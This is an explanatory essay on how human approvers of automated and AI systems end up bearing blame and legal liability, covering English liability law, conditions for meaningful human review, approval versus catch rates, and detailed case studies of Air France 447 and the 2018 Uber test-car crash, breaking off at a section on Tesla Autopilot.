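# Human approvers as liability sinks: the moral crumple zone in AI systems that need human sign-off

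## What a moral crumple zone is, and how an approver comes to carry the blame

Many automated systems act only after a person approves the action, or only while a person watches. In 2015, for example, Tesla proposed that a car in autonomous mode would change lanes only after the driver approved the change by clicking the turn signal. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites the proposal as a case of a human driver who is "at once superfluous and essential". By clicking, the driver becomes answerable for driving that the software does.

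An *approval gate* is a step, like that lane change, at which an automated system may not proceed until a person approves. The *approver* is the person who approves, signs for or has to monitor what the system does. The *maker* builds the system, and the *deployer* puts it to use. When a hospital buys diagnostic software, the software company is the maker, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor who accepts or rejects the output is the approver.

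When an AI system that needs human sign-off fails, the approver often takes the blame, even if they had little information, time or power to prevent the failure. This is unfair, and it may also make the system less safe. If whoever signs off is liable, a firm may have a reason to keep a human review that catches few errors, and less reason to build a *bounded design*, a system that stays safe because of limits on what it can do, such as a narrow task, restricted access or reversible actions.

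### Blame and liability

The anthropologist Elish based the term *moral crumple zone* on a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the driver from the force. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, and the technology appears sound.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. On April 11 the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish does not deny the human error, but she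 objects that the headline leaves out everyone else. The plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble from a clogged pipe, and the control room's designers had not given the operators a direct reading of the water level.

Under Elish's definition, the human may end up bearing the brunt "accidentally or intentionally", so calling someone a moral crumple zone does not accuse a company of having planned it. Evidence that a firm kept an approver in order to shed blame is rare. Claims about what a firm intended, what its arrangement produced and what a court then did each need separate proof.

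The definition also includes legal responsibility, but Elish relies mostly on press coverage and accident reports, and says that her article does not cover legal theories of liability. Public and legal blame can fall on different parties. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, which she also analyses, American news outlets blamed the pilots, but a court much later convicted two companies.

Not every automated failure produces a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technician's display had shown an error and indicated that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish offers two explanations: the story broke after months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software, and the technician had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Both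 are plausible, but we can't tell from one case which of them mattered.

Other writers have since applied the term to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong medicines. The blame falls on the nurse whose job has become catching the chatbot's mistakes.

In legal terms, a *liability sink* is a person who bears legal responsibility for a system's errors in place of its maker or deployer. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Their example is software that reads a diabetic patient's electronic records and recommends insulin. The clinician can accept or replace the recommendation, and guidance from the National Health Service in England requires the clinician to make the final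 decision. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

The article is a warning that its authors argue from legal doctrine. It reports no judgment against a clinician who followed an AI system. (Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

The terms "moral crumple zone" and "liability sink" overlap, but one can apply without the other. A nurse vilified by newspapers can be a moral crumple zone even if nobody sues, and a doctor can be a liability sink in a case that no newspaper covers.

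### How liability reaches each party

English law is the main example here because English lawyers have recently written a good deal about AI liability. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the statement; its author, Whittaker, belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters. Very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so the statement is best read as an informed forecast of what judges would do.

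A person is liable in negligence if they owed someone a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. According to Whittaker, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not, at least for uses it could not foresee. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, adds that even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, but that a defendant who took all reasonable precautions has breached no duty. An injured person therefore has to find somebody who was careless, and an approver who clicked through a warning is an obvious candidate.

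The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, but it is a poor route for claims over faulty AI systems. The Act probably does not cover software sold without hardware, though the Law Commission intends to review that. Lawton and colleagues list further obstacles. The claimant has to identify and prove the defect in a system that even experts may be unable to explain. Courts assess the product as it was when the producer supplied it, so later updates do not count. The producer can also argue that the state of the art did not allow it to do better. Because of these obstacles, a patient's lawyer will usually pursue a claim against the clinician instead.

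Companies in a supply chain can agree by contract who pays. A contract between a software maker and a hospital does not remove the patient's claim against the hospital, but it affects whether the hospital or its doctor can get any of the money back. A clinician who loses a negligence case may seek a contribution from the maker. Lawton and colleagues point out that the clinician would have to show that the maker was itself liable to the patient, and that the maker's terms may exclude such claims. Similarly, the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* describes a "squeezed middle" of application developers and deployers, who are more likely to be liable for negligence and may be unable to pass that liability up to the company whose model they use.

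Doctors, lawyers and architects owe a professional duty of reasonable skill and care, which courts measure by what competent members of the profession ordinarily do. According to Whittaker, a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to validate its outputs, or failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. The Law Commission asks whether a doctor who overrules a diagnostic system, in a field where such systems outperform people, could be in breach if the patient then comes to harm. If so, an approver could be liable for wrongly rejecting a system's output as well as for wrongly accepting it.

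*Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. According to the UNC School of Government's *Accidents Happen, But Who's Responsible?*, a guide to North Carolina law, the injured person must show that the person who caused the harm was negligent, was an employee, and was negligent in the course of the job. An online US law textbook on Open Casebook adds that an employer is generally not liable for the negligence of independent contractors.

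An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does, and the claimant has to find a human who was careless. Lawton and colleagues explain that suing the doctor is attractive because the doctor, at the end of the chain, is the easiest target, and the employer, which is liable for the doctor's carelessness, can pay.

### When a signature protects the firm

A finding that an employee was at fault makes the employer liable for damages, so blaming the employee does not usually free the employer from paying. Pressure to blame the approver can therefore come from the victim's lawyers as much as from the company.

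The *retained share* measures this as the fraction of the harm's cost that a firm still bears after a person has signed. Suppose that a wrong approval costs a patient £1 million. If the approver was a doctor on the hospital's staff and the patient recovers the whole sum from the hospital, the hospital's retained share is 100%. If the doctor was an independent contractor and a court holds only the doctor liable, the hospital's retained share is zero. The software maker may pay nothing in either case, because the doctor was never its employee. An English hospital may still be liable when the doctor is a contractor, because an NHS trust owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate. Whittaker notes that the trust cannot escape liability by blaming a third-party developer for a defective tool.

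A signature protects a firm from liability mainly when the signer is an outsider, such as a customer or an independent professional. A driver who accepts responsibility for monitoring the car, for example, is the carmaker's customer. A hospital doctor who approves an AI system's output works for the hospital but not for the software company, so the doctor's approval can protect the software company and still leave the hospital fully exposed to liability.

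An employer can pay damages on an employee's behalf, but it cannot serve a criminal sentence or lose a professional licence in the employee's place. Convicting the company as well is often hard. According to the Law Commission, prosecutors generally have to attribute a relevant individual's conduct and state of mind to the company, unless a specific rule provides another way.

Human sign-off can also change which rules apply to a system. UK data protection law requires special safeguards for decisions that a machine makes alone, so a firm may benefit from having a person in the process. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said that token involvement is not enough. *Meaningful human involvement*, published by the ICO, describes a hiring manager who "rubber-stamped" the rejection of candidates with low automated scores, and it treats the decision as solely automated.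 In medicine, Lawton and colleagues observe that selling a system as clinical support, with a clinician making the final decision, gets it to market faster and more cheaply than selling it as a diagnostic tool.

Outside these situations, a firm may still find it convenient to blame its own employee, for instance in the press, but doing so is unlikely to reduce the damages.

### What a real review needs

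Some approvers deserve the blame. A lawyer who files invented case citations from a chatbot could have looked the cases up, and the Law Commission has no difficulty in holding that lawyer responsible. The operators at Three Mile Island could not read a gauge that did not exist. A review is real only if the approver has four things:

1. **Information.** The approver has to know what the system is about to do, and enough about its weaknesses to recognise a bad request. A clinician who does not know which patients the software misjudges lacks this, however senior he or she is.
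2. **Time.** An approver who handles 1,000 requests in an eight-hour day has just under 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) doubts that anyone can review AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) one decision at a time, because they make hundreds of decisions across a network.
3. **Authority to refuse.** A "no" has to stop the action. UK regulators say that human intervention in an AI agent's decisions "cannot be tokenistic", and Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means* reports that they expect reviewers to have the discretion to alter the decision.
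4. **No penalty for refusing.** Formal authority is worth little to an employee who loses a bonus or a job by using it. The ICO's view in 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) derives a similar list from moral responsibility. It says an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (adequate knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. These only loosely match the four practical conditions. Fitting intentions are about what the overseer wants, whereas an employer imposes penalties, which can quickly wear down good intentions. How much knowledge or power an overseer needs also depends on the setting.

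When the conditions are missing, oversight becomes *hollow oversight*, human review that is formally in place but seldom catches errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, and creates an illusion of human control. For this reason, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends starting with bounded design, which limits where, when and how anyone may use AI in a safety-critical decision, and only then adding a well-prepared human reviewer.

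Even an approver who has all four can still make mistakes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite other available evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. The Law Commission distinguishes it from automation complacency, in which an operator assumes that a reliable system is infallible and monitors it less actively. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that the human check stops being useful if the approver treats the suggestion as beyond challenge.

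*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval. It is closely related to complacency, but it grows with the number of requests rather than with the system's good record. An approver can easily suffer from both. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, "yes" is the right answer to the other 99, so an approver who says it out of habit feels competent.

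### Why an approval rate proves little

Companies can easily measure the *approval rate*, the share of all requests that the approver approves. But safety depends on the *catch rate*, the share of harmful or wrong requests that the approver stops, and the approval rate is a poor guide to it.

Suppose two reviewers each get the same 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The first reads carefully and refuses all 10, along with 20 safe ones out of caution. She has approved 97% of the requests and caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The second refuses 30 requests at random without reading any. He has also approved 97%, so the two look the same on a dashboard that shows only approvals. But on average he catches only 0.3 of the dangerous requests, or 3%, and about 74% of the time he catches none.

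This is because dangerous requests are rare. If they make up 1% of all requests, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Variation in how many safe requests a reviewer refuses can easily hide that difference.

A very high approval rate can show that a reviewer is missing most dangerous requests, provided that someone knows roughly how many requests are dangerous, but no approval rate can show that the review works. Reviewers cannot catch more dangerous requests than they refuse, so if $a$ is the approval rate and $d$ is the share of requests that are dangerous, the catch rate is at most $(1-a)/d$. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who approves 99.9% of them has refused only one request, and so has caught at most one of the ten dangerous ones. A reviewer who approves 97% has refused 30, which could include all ten dangerous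 requests or none of them.

To measure the catch rate, a firm needs to know the right answers independently of the approver. It can do this by planting errors. If it adds 50 known-bad requests to the queue and the approver stops 20, it can estimate a catch rate of 40%. The ICO's *Human review* suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which the tester submits deliberately misleading information. It also tells firms to log each override and the reasoning behind the final decision. Alternatively, someone with more time can later re-examine a sample of what the approver let through.

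Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, in which case the estimate overstates how well the reviewer catches real errors. An audit finds only the mistakes that the auditor can recognise.

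## Air France 447: pilots blamed, then two companies convicted

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. American news outlets blamed the pilots. In May 2026 a French appeals court convicted the airline and the planemaker of manslaughter, and its presiding judge said nothing could be held against the crew.

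The autopilot did most of the flying, and the pilots had to watch it and take over if it stopped. This made them approvers in the wider sense, though they did not approve requests one by one.

### The last four and a half minutes

France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in their *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The plane was an Airbus A330, on which the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a *control law*. Under normal law the computers limit what a pilot can do. They stop the pilot from raising the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so far that the wing *stalls*, or loses lift. A pilot recovers from a stall by pushing the nose down.

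At around 2:02 a.m. (UTC) the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the other was 37 and had 6,547. At 2:10:05 the airspeed readings went wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The computers also switched to a form of *alternate law*, a flight control mode that still warns of a stall but no longer prevents one.

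The younger copilot took the controls and pulled the nose up while he struggled to stop the plane from rolling. It climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. The left display showed correct airspeeds again after 29 seconds and the right after about a minute, but he kept pulling back. At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating "stall", and the warning lasted 54 seconds. He set full thrust and kept raising the nose. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

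The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The measured airspeed had dropped below 60 knots, where the system treats the angle of attack as invalid and gives no warning. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by mistakenly pulling up again, which silenced it. The plane hit the water at 2:14:28, still stalled.

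The two sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel what the other is doing. Elish gives this some weight and describes one pilot pushing forward while the other pulled back. The simultaneous inputs in the BEA's history of the flight came about 40 seconds before impact, too late to have caused the stall. The separate sticks may have done more harm earlier, when the second copilot was telling his colleague to descend and couldn't feel how hard the other man was pulling back. But this is conjecture, and the BEA doesn't list the sidesticks among the causes.

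### What the investigators found and what the press kept

The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not apportion blame, but its findings about the crew were blunt. The copilots noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Neither mentioned the stall warning, and none of the three pilots recognised the stall.

It also tried to explain why trained pilots behaved this way. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls in a simulator at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

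The cockpit alerts and displays did not help the pilots either. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed only a string of messages about the consequences. An alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The *flight director*, a pair of crossbars on the main display, shows a pilot which way to steer. The crossbars vanished when the airspeed readings failed and later reappeared by themselves, at one point set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thought the copilot had probably tried to follow them.

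The BEA found that earlier crews who had the same fault, and lost their airspeed readings in cruise, never applied the emergency manoeuvre for it and tended to dismiss stall warnings as spurious. It concluded that another crew might well have ignored the first brief warnings, as this one did. However, the earlier crews had stayed close to their flight path, so the sharp climb was this crew's own error.

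Having pilots as a fallback also seems to have made the faulty sensors look less urgent. Airbus, Air France and the authorities all knew that Pitot probes could ice up. According to the BEA, they considered the risk under control because pilots had a procedure for losing airspeed and no known incident had taken a plane far off its path. They did not notice that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. EASA, the European regulator, reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make new probes mandatory. Airbus and Air France had decided to replace the old ones anyway, and the first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

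This is very close to hollow oversight, because everyone counted on a procedure that pilots rarely carried out as written. The BEA does not suggest that anyone relied on the pilots in order to have somebody to blame.

Little of this made the headlines. CNN's headline was "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly", and Elish points out that the probes' pending replacement came up only in the second half of the story. The trade press was more balanced. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) opened with both the iced probes and the crew's "inappropriate control inputs".

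The BEA's report made it easy to reduce the story to pilot error. Its synopsis lists six events that led to the crash, five of them failings of the crew. The report does not list the factors that explain those failings, such as training and cockpit design, until page 200.

### Why only the pilot could have failed

Elish considers how aviation rules divide responsibility, not just careless reporting. A US regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. The rule has been in place for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying, and she notes that courts have consistently upheld it.

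Regulators certify the autopilot as software. It counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when something goes wrong. No certificate covers how well people and software manage the handover. If the autopilot hands over as certified and the plane then crashes, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

Her account of Flight 447 has a gap because the rules she cites did not govern the flight. The plane was French and flying from Brazil to France, and the certification guidance she relies on is for small aircraft. Her argument works better as a description of how aviation regulators tend to think.

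The BEA independently supports that reading. Certification assumes a crew of ordinary skill with suitable training, but regulators had no method for checking that the training was suitable. On a conventional plane, a pilot who slows towards a stall can feel it coming because they have to pull the stick further and further back. Regulators had also accepted that the A330 gives no such cue, because its computers would prevent the stall. Under alternate law, the computers no longer did this, and the pilots still had no cue. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the copilot's failure to recognise what was happening.

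The industry had encouraged pilots to trust the protection. In 1986 an expert told a newspaper that the Airbus A320, an earlier model with similar controls, would protect everyone on board from "any dumb moves by the pilot". The BEA suspected that the copilot on Flight 447 held a common belief that the plane could not stall. If so, a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

Elish had come to the subject through court cases. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (2015), a history of twentieth-century autopilot litigation that she wrote with Tim Hwang, found that "pilot error" was a regular catch-all explanation for accidents. In 1974 Jerome Lederer, a leading figure in accident investigation, had objected that the label does not explain why an accident happened, and proposed more specific categories, such as pilot error induced by the aircraft's design. These criticisms do not prove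 that courts were wrong to blame the pilot in any particular case. Elish also credits automation with making air travel much safer.

Her two other historical cases suggest when operators get blamed. At Three Mile Island, even the presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor, whereas the press blamed the computer for the Therac-25's radiation overdoses. Elish argues that the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, while the systems at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 performed as designed. That description fits Three Mile Island less well, because a valve jammed there. It fits Flight 447 better, since even the probes that froze met stricter requirements than those for certification.

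Flight 447 is a poor fit for her other explanation, that operators get the blame when a story breaks before anyone has looked into the causes. The CNN story appeared in July 2012, after three years of investigation. If anything, the case suggests that a machine which meets its specification can leave the operator exposed to blame even after a thorough inquiry. (Elish extends the argument to the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018.)

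### Does being answerable make people check?

Holding pilots responsible would be easier to defend if it made them check the automation more carefully. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested this in experiments in the late 1990s.

*Automation Bias* (1998) tested 25 professional pilots in a simulator with a modern automated cockpit. Some automated functions failed without any alert, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. In another test, the warning system indicated an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered further signs of fire that had never appeared.

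The researchers had told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable made them more careful, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, tested 80 students on a simpler flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted reliable instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time. In a follow-up, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the same researchers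 found that students made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

So accountability helped students but had no clear effect on pilots. The first study had only 25 pilots, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It's also possible that professionals already feel responsible, so telling them they're accountable adds little. If so, making a doctor or a pilot legally liable for an automated system's mistakes would probably do less to make them careful than one might hope.

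Flight 447 was more complicated than what happened in the simulator, because the copilot seems to have trusted one automated cue, the flight director, and disbelieved another, the stall warning.

### The acquittal and the conviction

Investigating judges dismissed the case against the two companies in 2019, but it still came to trial in 2022. In April 2023 the Paris criminal court acquitted both. It found that they had been negligent and recognised their civil liability, but held that nobody had proved a certain causal link between the negligence and the crash. The prosecutors had asked for an acquittal, but they then appealed and asked for a conviction at the second trial in autumn 2025. *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Zougmore, 2026) reports the prosecutors' view that the companies were criminally liable despite the pilots' errors.

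On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum for corporate manslaughter.

The two courts differed mainly over causation. The lower court had looked for a definite link between each company's conduct and the crash. The appeal judges held that any fault that contributed to an accident can support a conviction, even if it was not the only cause, according to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, which draws on the written judgment. They treated the crash as the result of faults that had accumulated over time, with the pilots' actions coming late in that sequence.

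Airbus knew of 20 high-altitude icing incidents by the day of the crash. The court held that Airbus had underestimated how serious they were and had not properly informed the airlines. It faulted Air France for not training pilots to handle several failures at once and for paying too little attention to crews' reports of similar incidents.

The judges did not rule out piloting errors, but Boursorama reports that they thought the crew lacked the means to deal with an "extremely complex" failure. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the pilots had done everything they could and that nothing could be held against them.

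A conviction required only a contributing fault, so "solely and entirely responsible" goes further than it had to. The phrase is still consistent with the BEA's findings, because a pilot can make a mistake that brings down a plane without being to blame for it if nobody prepared him for the situation. Nearly fourteen years before the conviction, the BEA had set out the missing training and the poor use of earlier incidents. Its account is therefore closer to the court's than *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, suggests when it describes a gulf between a crash report focused mainly on the pilots and the court's wider account.

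Both companies have denied criminal liability throughout. At the appeal trial, an Airbus representative argued that human factors had been decisive, according to Swissinfo's *Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel pour le crash du Rio-Paris*. Air France's representative, Pascal Weil, said the airline could have provided high-altitude training but had "sincerely believed it was unnecessary". After the verdict, Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at both stages, but did not mention that the prosecutors had since changed their minds.

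Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, which reviews questions of law. The convictions were therefore not final as of May 2026. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, told Reuters that another full retrial was possible, and lawyers expected the process to last years.

### Seventeen years and €225,000

Each company's fine works out to less than €1,000 per victim. Insurance Journal equates the fine to a few minutes of either company's revenue, so it can hardly deter anyone financially. Damage to the companies' reputations may matter more, and the families said this was what they cared about.

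The pilots were a moral crumple zone but not a liability sink, because blaming them had not freed the companies from civil liability. Even the court that acquitted the companies had recognised that liability. The pilots died in the crash, so blame could harm only their reputations. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son on the flight and leads the victims' association, said the guilty verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

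The misplaced blame did not stop investigators from recommending improvements either. By 2012 the BEA had issued 41 safety recommendations, including that regulators require practice in handling stalls at high altitude and consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack. It could do this because aviation separates safety investigations from decisions about liability. In a field with no such investigator, a lawsuit or a newspaper story may be the only inquiry, so wrongly blaming human error is more likely to leave the real fault in place.

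Moving the blame back to the companies took unusual persistence and exceptionally good evidence. The relatives kept going through a dismissal and an acquittal. TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447* reports that the pilots' union SNPL joined the case at the start of the judicial investigation to argue that the crew alone could not explain the accident. After almost two years, search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed, with some 1,300 measurements of what the plane and its crew had done. A nurse who accepts a bad recommendation from a computer leaves far less of a record, and the harm may affect only one patient, so few people would spend 17 years trying to clear her name.

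## Drivers as monitors: the Uber test car and Tesla Autopilot

Automated cars record what their sensors detect and what the driver does. For two fatal crashes in the United States, these records are detailed enough to follow events almost second by second. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across the road while the car's driver was looking down towards her phone. In Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a college student while the car's owner was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

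Both drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and each could probably have prevented their crash by doing so. The Uber driver was an employee, whom the company had trained and could film or dismiss, while the Tesla driver was a customer. A company can supervise a customer much less closely than an employee, yet it can leave the customer with far more of the loss when something goes wrong.

### How the Uber car failed to stop

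Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which did all the driving on mapped test routes. The driver had to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software then kept changing its classification of her:

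| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and moving along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
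| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

Uber had not programmed the system to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. Its training course made drivers practise with motorised dummies that represented jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. Uber knew about this hazard but left it out of the software and relied on its drivers to handle it.

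At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system registered an emergency because avoiding the woman now required braking harder than Uber allowed. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During that second the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car did not alert the driver that the delay had begun.

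The alert came when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even then the car planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had programmed it to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. The driver started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these features off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

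Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying how the woman walked. With automatic braking, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British testing firm, Thatcham Research, drove a standard XC90 at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

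### The driver and her supervisors

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The driver's streaming account was playing a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds, while the car travelled more than 300 feet.

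She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not used it.

Uber had little reason to think she was a bad driver, because it had hardly monitored her. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. A camera faced her throughout, but investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Managers said they made spot checks infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone ban, and it dismissed nine of them.

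Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people: a driver who watched the road and a second person who noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and assigned both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that this change removed a second observer and gave the driver a reason to look away from the road. It probably also weakened supervision, because Uber encouraged drivers to report each other's violations, and a driver working alone has no colleague in the car to report her.

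The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited research in which people were worse at detecting an automated system's failures when those failures were rare. The pilots in the cockpit experiments also missed many failures that came without an alert. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. A driver who looks down for 26 seconds and finds the car still safely in its lane has some evidence that looking down is harmless. Each uneventful trip may add to that evidence, even though the car can still fail on the next one.

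But complacency does not explain everything she did. The show started playing before the car reached the public road, so her attention did not simply drift during the trip. Earlier uneventful trips may have made her confident enough to start the show. The investigators analysed her glances on only one trip, so we can't tell from their figures whether she had been more careful when she was new to the job.

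### Blame after Tempe

Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would "likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. Elish describes how websites and television stations looped the footage from inside the car, and how quickly the coverage came to treat the driver as the cause. *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), from MIT Technology Review, says that the first headlines focused on Uber and that attention shifted to the driver within a few days.

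The footage of the road made the driver look less at fault than she was, because the pedestrian becomes visible on it only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the site at the same hour could see much better than the video showed. In a test there, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

In its final report, the NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Like the BEA, the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. But listing the driver's failure first still makes it easy to attribute the crash to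 a driver distracted by her phone.

According to MIT Technology Review, by May 2019 Uber had been cleared of all criminal liability, but the driver could still face charges of vehicular manslaughter. Traffic rules help explain the difference. Arizona forbids watching videos while driving and requires drivers to take care not to hit pedestrians, even those crossing illegally. No comparable rule covered Uber's choices. The NTSB noted that switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking broke no federal safety standard, because no standard required cars to have it. There were also no federal standards for automated driving systems, and companies could choose whether to submit an assessment of their own safety. Arizona did not review the safety of test programmes before they began. As with the pilots of Flight 447, the rules covered the human's possible failures in detail but included almost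 nothing about the system around her.

Elish presents the driver as a likely moral crumple zone. The label fits the driver less well than it fits the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a clear view of the road and could have taken control by touching the brake or the wheel. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled automatic braking or the empty seat beside her. She can be at fault for using her phone and still take blame for Uber's decisions.

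Blaming the driver would have done little to protect Uber from a civil claim, because she was its employee and a claimant could also have sued over Uber's own conduct.

### Autopilot and the crash in Key Largo

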